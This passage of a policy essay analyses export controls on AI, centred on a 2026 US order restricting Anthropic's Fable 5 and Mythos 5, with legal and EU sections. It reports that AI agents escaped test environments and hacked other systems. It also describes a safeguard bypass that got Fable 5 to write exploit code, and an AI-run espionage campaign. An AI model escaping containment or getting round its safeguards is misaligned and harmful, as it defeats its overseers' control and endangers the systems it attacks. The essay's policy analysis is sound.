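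Spyware is easier to restrict than AI without harming legitimate users. Bromley and Maletta call spyware a "single-use" technology because companies design it solely for police and intelligence agencies. Apart from security researchers, few legitimate users suffer when a government refuses a licence. A restriction on a general-purpose model affects everyone who uses it to write software or summarise documents.

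### The China Rule

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the controls. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, a study of a rule the United States issued in June 2007 to keep certain civilian goods from the Chinese military. American exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a listed product was for military use in China. Many avoided doubtful sales.

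The draft rule covered 77 product categories, and officials removed 18 of them after public comments. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported products from any of the 59 categories that remained controlled before 2007 with firms that had imported only from the removed categories, and followed both groups until 2013. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, the difference that emerged after 2007 is the effect of the rule.

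The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American supply. The fall lasted throughout the study.

But the same firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The increase began soon after the rule and grew over time. Patents related to the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%, and patents on other subjects also rose. Related patents rose by 361% among Chinese companies that supplied the controlled goods to affected firms, though from a very low base. The estimates imply an increase from about 2 to about 9 patents a year for every 100 suppliers.

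The fall in imports from the United States is the firmest result. Officials had removed the 18 products partly because they had less military value and were available from other countries, so the two groups of firms may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues matched similar firms more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method left several of the innovation results uncertain, probably because it used far fewer firms. The supplier data began only in 2014, so some of these companies may have won their customers after 2007 because they had innovated.

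More patents do not necessarily mean that China caught up. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the research raised productivity in the long run, and the affected firms' sales fell slightly relative to those of the comparison group. According to a Hoover Institution comparison of American controls on the Soviet Union and on China, a country's own organisation of research affects its innovation more than foreign restrictions do. The China Rule results suggest that restrictions also affect innovation, but a less well-organised economy might have responded differently.

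The controlled goods included semiconductors, so the study is a closer precedent for today's controls on AI chips than for restrictions on models. A firm that loses access to a foreign model may be able to download a replacement, which is impossible with a physical component, so substitution is likely to be faster and the initial loss smaller. The incentive to build a domestic alternative remains.

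### Satellite navigation

Of these cases, GPS is the most like a hosted model, because its users depend on a signal that the US government can withhold. Most users never lost the signal, but the possibility of losing it increased the appeal of the rival systems that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The American government kept its advantage in satellite navigation for a long time. Europe's Galileo began offering services only in December 2016, and China completed its global network in 2020. Countries also had reasons to build their own systems besides the fear of being denied access to GPS. The Soviet Union launched the first satellites of what is now Russia's system in 1982, during the Cold War, and would have wanted its own military system whatever the Americans promised.

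An alternative to American AI may be quicker to obtain than an alternative to GPS, but harder to sustain. Galileo will keep doing much the same job as GPS as long as Europe maintains the satellites, whereas an AI developer soon falls behind unless it keeps paying to train new models.

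## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, and the licensing that followed

The United States first applied export controls to an AI model, rather than to the chips that train one, on 12 June 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. It lifted them 18 days later. Anthropic described each step in public, whereas the encryption rules lasted for decades and left historians to work out their effects.

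### From a limited preview to a shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski relay the company's claim that the model found critical vulnerabilities by itself in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave about 50 organisations access to find and repair flaws in their own software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

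On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of such models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, before the review existed. The two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and Anthropic described it as "safe for general use". Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

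The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals from every country. Lawyers also doubt that letting someone query a hosted model counts as an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on that ground.

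Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had Fable 5 | Who had Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | The general public | Vetted security partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
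| 26 June | Commerce grants a partial exemption | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 30 June to 1 July | Commerce lifts the requirement, and Fable 5 returns the next day | The general public | The US organisations approved on 26 June, with talks continuing about other partners |

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Researchers at Amazon had found one way to bypass them, getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions anonymous reports that the government was worried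 about a group linked to China, but treats them as unconfirmed.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the bypass uncover only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Before launch, the company, the American and British governments and outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

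By the end of June, Anthropic had reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, which its first statement had not mentioned. The tested models included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover.

These tests are the best evidence the episode offers for the sceptics' first premise, although Anthropic ran them itself and badly wanted this result. If the government meant to keep attackers from getting what the Amazon researchers had obtained, the order did not achieve that. But the bypass also exposed a weakness in the safeguard, and officials may have worried less about those few vulnerabilities than about what the next bypass would release. Tests of Haiku and Kimi cannot show what that would be.

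Anthropic responds to this worry by setting its classifiers to block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones that both attackers and defenders might make, and a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor bypass therefore reaches only requests within the margin or slightly beyond it. Anthropic classes every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. The drawback is that the model refuses many legitimate requests.

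Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that the industry score each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find out about it. The first criterion is a test for substitutes, and on Anthropic's figures the Amazon finding would score very low on it. Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had compared the bypass with existing tools.

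Security may not have been the only motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. According to Bove, Politico reported that the company had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If officials partly wanted to discipline one company, the breadth of the order is a poor guide to how a government would respond to the risk alone.

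Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted Congress to create the power by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### The terms of return

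Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, came back first. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore it to a list of about a hundred American companies and agencies, presumably because its users would be known. The original order had required Anthropic to exclude foreigners from a product it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which it couldn't do. Admitting named organisations was feasible and took two weeks.

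Four days later Commerce lifted the licence requirement altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

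Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help them. It will quickly tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised computing power for government research and help with a voluntary industry standard. The company trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

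The government made its most lasting gain in visibility, one of the four standards of effectiveness. It may not have needed the order for that, because Anthropic had already been testing models with federal agencies for nearly two years. The new classifier is a lasting burden on legitimate users. If Anthropic is right that the bypass enabled only routine defensive work, then most of what the classifier now blocks is also routine defensive work.

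### Reactions abroad

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to both models without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no contractual remedy. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the order barred British citizens from using the model. Some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

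Woodward and Rogoyski say this is hard to achieve because the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems. They advise smaller countries to combine several cheaper measures: negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computers for running models, open-weight models in reserve, and projects shared with neighbours. A country that did all this would still lack a frontier model, but it would lose less from the next order. They also think the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

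Foreign developers treated the order as an advertising opportunity. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could use regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they would control their own fate. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of the three foreign releases was a coincidence. They are probably right about the marketing, but Z.ai's subscribers had GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and a frontier-scale model takes far longer than a day to train. The order may have affected how Z.ai sold the model, and perhaps when it released the weights, but Z.ai must have built it for other reasons.

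Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024, and in 2026 they had roughly 61% of usage among the top models. Most of the rise must have come before the June order, since it began about a year and a half earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser connect it with American controls on chips. At a steady rate, the share would have gained a little over 3 percentage points a month, or about 2 points during the 18 days of the order. Showing that the order sped up the rise would require weekly figures that break clearly from the earlier trend.

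The figure is also a weak measure of world demand. It covers only the top models on one service, so the two percentages may not have the same base. Because OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, a few customers running huge automated jobs on a cheap model can shift the total. The total also excludes people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

### What 18 days can establish

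The case is good evidence that a government can shut off a hosted model. Commerce sent one letter to one company, and both models were unavailable worldwide by the end of the night. It is equally good evidence that a government can't suddenly exclude people by nationality if the provider has never had to record it.

Side effects are also easy to establish in a case like this. A customer who had Fable 5 at five o'clock and lost it by midnight can attribute the loss to the order without a comparison group.

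Any attacks the order prevented are much harder to count, because nobody knows how many attackers would have used Fable 5 in those 18 days. It had been on sale for only three days, so few attackers can have come to depend on it, and they could still use Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model. The order also applied to everyone at once, leaving no similar group with access for comparison, so even a sharp fall in attacks might have had some other cause. The study of the China Rule had a comparison group and six years of data.

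Eighteen days is also short compared with the time attacks take to come to light. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, run largely by an AI system, that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. An attack that someone began with Fable 5 in early June, or abandoned for lack of it, might not have shown up in anyone's figures until the autumn. Anthropic could come closest to establishing whether the order prevented harm, by checking which accounts had attempted attacks with Fable 5 before the shutdown and what they did with its other models afterwards. Without such a study, the case is not evidence either way.

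The order gained only 18 days, about a tenth of the six-month lag that CEPS estimates. For 14 of those days, the defenders who might have used the time had also lost access to Mythos 5.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to send Chinese-born researchers home and make investors doubt American AI companies. Investors do not seem to have been put off for long. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It will take years to see whether foreign governments will pay for alternatives. A restriction that Commerce withdrew within three weeks may have worried them less than a permanent one would have, but Lutnick's option to reimpose it gives them more reason to worry.

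### Voluntary review and de facto licensing

OpenAI was affected before Anthropic's models were back. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. Without any licence requirement, the request had delayed that release for 12 days, two-thirds as long as the formal order had kept Fable 5 from the public.

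Executive Order 14409 was supposed to provide a more orderly process. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies test models against a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA director decides which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. This is capability-level regulation, at least in form. The order also includes a use-level measure, which tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce added a product-level restriction on two named models.

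The executive order and the June restriction worked against each other. The order told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The restriction then cut off everyone, including every American hospital and bank, from the two newest models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the launch and without any formal test or agreed threshold.

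Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the strongest claim about the new system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the review is voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the government now carries an implicit threat. He worries that a president could secretly favour friendly companies or give one political party early access to a model. He accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

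Conner overstates his case when he says the June restriction contradicted the executive order. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but the disclaimer covers only what the section it appears in authorises, and Commerce acted under export law. His argument about the threat is better. Anthropic is the only developer known to have resisted a request to withdraw a model, and it faced a licence requirement within three days of the launch. The evidence is still thin because it covers only two companies over a few weeks in summer, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short preview anyway.

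The government has not published the rules, which makes the question hard to answer. An official confirmed on 3 August that the review framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that others would have to guess at its contents, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the administration had also told the Commerce Department's own testing unit to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies implemented the executive order.

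One detail did become public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models would not need to go through the review. If so, the review would cover models that a provider can still withdraw after release but leave out those that nobody can recall. The reason may be commercial, since American open-weight developers compete with Chinese companies that face no such review. The exemption makes little sense as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, unless officials are confident that open models will stay well behind closed ones.

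The secrecy favours large companies too. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). By September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public did not know: which models the framework covers, who has read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

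### Anthropic's own pause

The most recent restriction came from a developer. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He had also delayed the next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay did not affect models Anthropic already sold, as Rojas (2026) noted on 3 December in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

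This kind of limit avoids several faults of the June order. Because Anthropic holds the model back before release, no customer loses a tool they already relied on. The company doesn't have to check anyone's nationality, and the government doesn't have to stretch export law.

But the limit applies only to Anthropic. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, by the spring a competitor could be selling something similar to whatever Anthropic withholds, and a Chinese developer might match it within a year. A short pause can still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to build better safeguards, because its models are among those that attackers would most like to use.

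Amodei proposes that the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would bind OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, but it would have much less power over Moonshot or Z.ai. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

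## What national law can reach

Commerce issued the June order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over exports of "dual-use" products and knowledge, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can certainly give Anthropic orders because it is an American company, but it is much less certain that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its models.

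### How export law applies to a model

Whether a developer needs a licence depends on the following steps:

1. The item must be subject to the regulations. Items in the United States and American items abroad generally are, along with some foreign products made with American technology. Published software generally is not.
2. Some rule must require a licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, which has no entry for model weights. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.
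3. An export must take place. Sending or taking the item out of the country counts, and so does a deemed export to a foreign national inside it.
4. The company must then get a licence or qualify for an exception before it goes ahead.

An "is informed" letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, often before imposing public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter covering nearly every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. It excluded US permanent residents, whom the regulations treat like Americans.

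The letter did not fit well with the rule on military-intelligence users that Commerce cited. As Harvard Law Review points out, Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That power is a more natural basis for restricting a new AI model, but it still applies only to exports.

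### Whether using a hosted model is an export

BIS had long reassured cloud companies on this point, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer sends the results abroad. In 2014 it concluded that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, as long as they do not download it. This guidance let online software companies grow without treating every foreign login as a possible export. A foreign customer of a hosted model is in much the same position, since only the model's answers cross the border.

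Whether the order could cover foreign nationals inside the United States depended on the meaning of "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not enough either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5's users never saw its weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the model's replies as a release. If that is right, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals in the United States.

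Commerce's best answer may be distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though programmers can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because reverse engineering is slow and difficult, whereas the three Chinese laboratories, by Anthropic's account, collected millions of answers. Even so, distillation is a much better reason for limiting bulk use by AI developers than for blocking ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian accountant with a question about a spreadsheet.

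In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 told a foreigner how to build such a tool, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and the foreigner would clearly have received it.

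But hardly any of the model's answers are like that. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models, not their outputs, and identified no controlled item that the outputs would help anyone make.

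An order covering only the weights would have had a stronger legal basis. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so such an order would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Commerce's critics have the better argument under the existing rules, but it is not conclusive. BIS wrote its advisory opinions about particular facts, not as a complete code, so it could try to distinguish an AI model from an accounting program. Legion Legaltech's June lawsuit may never produce a ruling, because Commerce lifted the order a week after the company sued. Anthropic had obeyed the order within hours. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may comply with an order of doubtful legality, so in practice Commerce can restrict hosted models more than the regulations clearly allow.

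### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle the matter with the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person, working remotely over a network, uses an item under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

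The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. But model weights on an American server are also an item under American jurisdiction, so the House text seems broad enough to cover hosted models. Latham & Watkins report that the Senate version specifically mentions access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question is not training a model, although a laboratory that distils it might be.

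Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that current law does not cover remote access, and Dave McCormick, a Senate sponsor, said that BIS has no authority to require a licence for it. Commerce could reply that Congress sometimes spells out a power an agency already has, but the sponsors' account of their bill would make that harder to argue.

The Senate received the House bill on 13 January, the last action recorded on it. An earlier version stalled there in 2024. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it becomes law, BIS must still write rules specifying which items and customers need a licence.

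Other measures address parts of the problem. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). In November, the department acted on chips with a rule on sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

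### Why published weights escape

A licence requirement usually does not cover an open-weight model, because the regulations do not apply to published software. This exclusion is straightforward to argue for gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might even have claimed it for Fable 5, but that seems harder to argue, since the public could use the model without obtaining the software.

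The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it first brought weights under export control. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published a week before Biden left office, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold BIS could adjust. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, developers could not export these weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies from a group of trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models, however powerful.

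The rule covered some models trained outside the United States. BIS treated a foreign data centre full of controlled American chips much like a factory that runs on American machinery. Closed weights trained there fell under US export law if they were above the threshold, even if no American had taken part in the training, and they stayed covered if a developer trained them further or compressed them. A developer in the Gulf might therefore have needed an American licence to send its own closed model to another country, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

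The rule never took full effect. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Commerce therefore had no list entry for model weights to rely on a year later.

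Congress could try to require a licence before anyone in the United States publishes the weights of a powerful model. The First Amendment would be the main obstacle. American courts rarely permit prior restraints, which are rules that block speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, yet they class limits on open release as a prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

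The encryption cases do not settle whether a government can require a licence for model weights. A court that sided with Daniel Bernstein could still uphold such a requirement, because other programmers could read and discuss his code, whereas nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers.

Such a licence would bind only developers subject to American law, and they would lose most of the benefits of open release. According to a Just Security article on software export bans, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, while the controls would do little about domestic misuse. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

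### Keeping foreign models out

Kimi K3 and V4-Pro present American officials with the reverse problem, a foreign product coming in. The best-known proposal is to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to send a listed company controlled goods, software or technology, but the list does not forbid them to download what that company has published. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access". If so, this would be largely because corporate lawyers dislike any dealings with a listed company. Listing might also make it harder for the developer to buy chips and train its next model, but weights already on American computers would still work.

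Commerce has another power that is better suited to imports. Executive Order 13873 lets officials act against foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology, and Commerce circulated draft rules in 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but an exemption in that Act, the Berman Amendment, bars the government from using it to control "informational materials". Legion Legaltech argues that even Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials. The argument is stronger for a free model file that anyone may copy and study, though such a file is still an unusual kind of publication.

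In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to restrict the video app TikTok under the same Act, partly because of the exemption. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld that law against a First Amendment challenge in January 2025. A ban on Chinese models would therefore probably be more likely to survive a legal challenge as a statute than as an executive order. But the Court relied on the danger that China could collect data about Americans through TikTok. A downloaded model can run on a computer that sends nothing to China, so the government would need a different justification.

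No law can remove every copy of a model whose weights are freely available online. For that reason, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls a ban "ultimately impossible", Open Source For You reports. But the same article lists Coinbase, Uber and Airbnb among the companies that use Chinese models to save money, and most companies like these would obey a ban because they have auditors, shareholders and a lot to lose.

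A ban would thus bind law-abiding businesses but miss criminals, as the sceptics' second premise predicts. How much this matters depends on the ban's purpose. If the government fears hidden flaws in software that American companies rely on, those companies are the right ones to regulate. There are some grounds for this worry. In a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when users appeared to be from the US government, though the firm had no proof that anyone had intended this. If the government mainly fears foreign hackers, banning Uber from using Kimi would do nothing to stop them.

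Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. A commentator for the Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative that someone hosts in Europe. Instead of a ban, he recommends prosecuting fraudulent accounts and trade-secret theft, and restricting prohibited companies' access to chips. He also notes that the government can decline to buy a product.

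Procurement rules face fewer legal obstacles, since they leave private customers free to use the same model. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) also describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would keep models from ten named Chinese companies out of the Defense Department. The section also covers derivatives, including models substantially distilled from a restricted one. This would stop a supplier from evading the restriction by renaming a Chinese model, but the department may struggle to prove where a model's training data came from.

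Procurement rules can affect private customers indirectly. A software company that sells to both banks and federal agencies may drop Chinese models to avoid maintaining two products. Many companies in the 1990s shipped only the weak version of their encryption for the same reason.

The government could also restrict hosted services rather than the model files. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because a company can't sell a hosted service to the public in secret. Customers who cared about price might then run the weights themselves.

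None of these proposals had become law by mid-October. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all the 2025 plans, but Axios reports that interest revived in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3. By then, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that, as of 15 October, Chinese developers had still not been listed over distillation.

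The full House and a Senate committee had passed separate versions of the defence bill by the same date (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing chip controls for the bill. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes capability-level regulation, with safety tests required for every model regardless of nationality.

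### How the European Union reaches foreign developers

The European Union regulates foreign developers through access to its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access through an API can count as placing a model on the market, and so can offering weights for free download as part of a business. A foreign developer must also appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of free, open-weight models are exempt from this duty unless the Act classes their model as a systemic risk, which depends partly on training compute.

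The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Most large American developers have too many European customers to ignore these powers, but a developer that finds the rules too burdensome can stop serving Europe.

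The Commission may soon test these powers on Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers think that such testing falls under the Act's exemption for research, The Next Web reported in October. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's case may depend on whether the agents were running on models that Europeans could already use. If the Commission loses, a developer could be fully subject to EU law when selling its models but largely free of it while testing the most dangerous ones.

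A developer with no assets, staff or customers in the EU is much harder to reach. If a small Chinese laboratory posts its model's weights on a website outside Europe, the Commission has no sales to stop and no European bank account from which to collect a fine, even if the Act applies. A Chinese court is unlikely to help. The Commission could press download platforms and cloud companies with European business to drop the model, and it could regulate European firms that build products on it.

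Control over market access also gives the Commission little power over people who attack Europe from outside. European law is better at making a product safer for Europeans to use than at keeping it from these attackers. If a developer withdraws its model from the EU, a hospital in Lyon loses access, but a gang in another country can keep using the model against the hospital.

### Whom a regulator can compel

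On most routes across a border, a regulator can give orders to somebody, but often not to the person it is worried about.

| Route across the border | Party a regulator can compel | Main legal power or obstacle | Who remains beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a domestic hosted model | The developer and its cloud host | US export authority is doubtful unless the Remote Access Security Act passes | Foreign resellers of access |
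| A foreign laboratory distils a domestic model | The host, which can limit or close accounts | Laws against fraud and trade-secret theft may apply | A laboratory with no assets in the country |
| A thief copies closed weights | The developer, before the theft | The government can require better security | A thief abroad |
| Foreign staff learn controlled technology | Their employer | Deemed-export rules apply | Former staff who have gone home |
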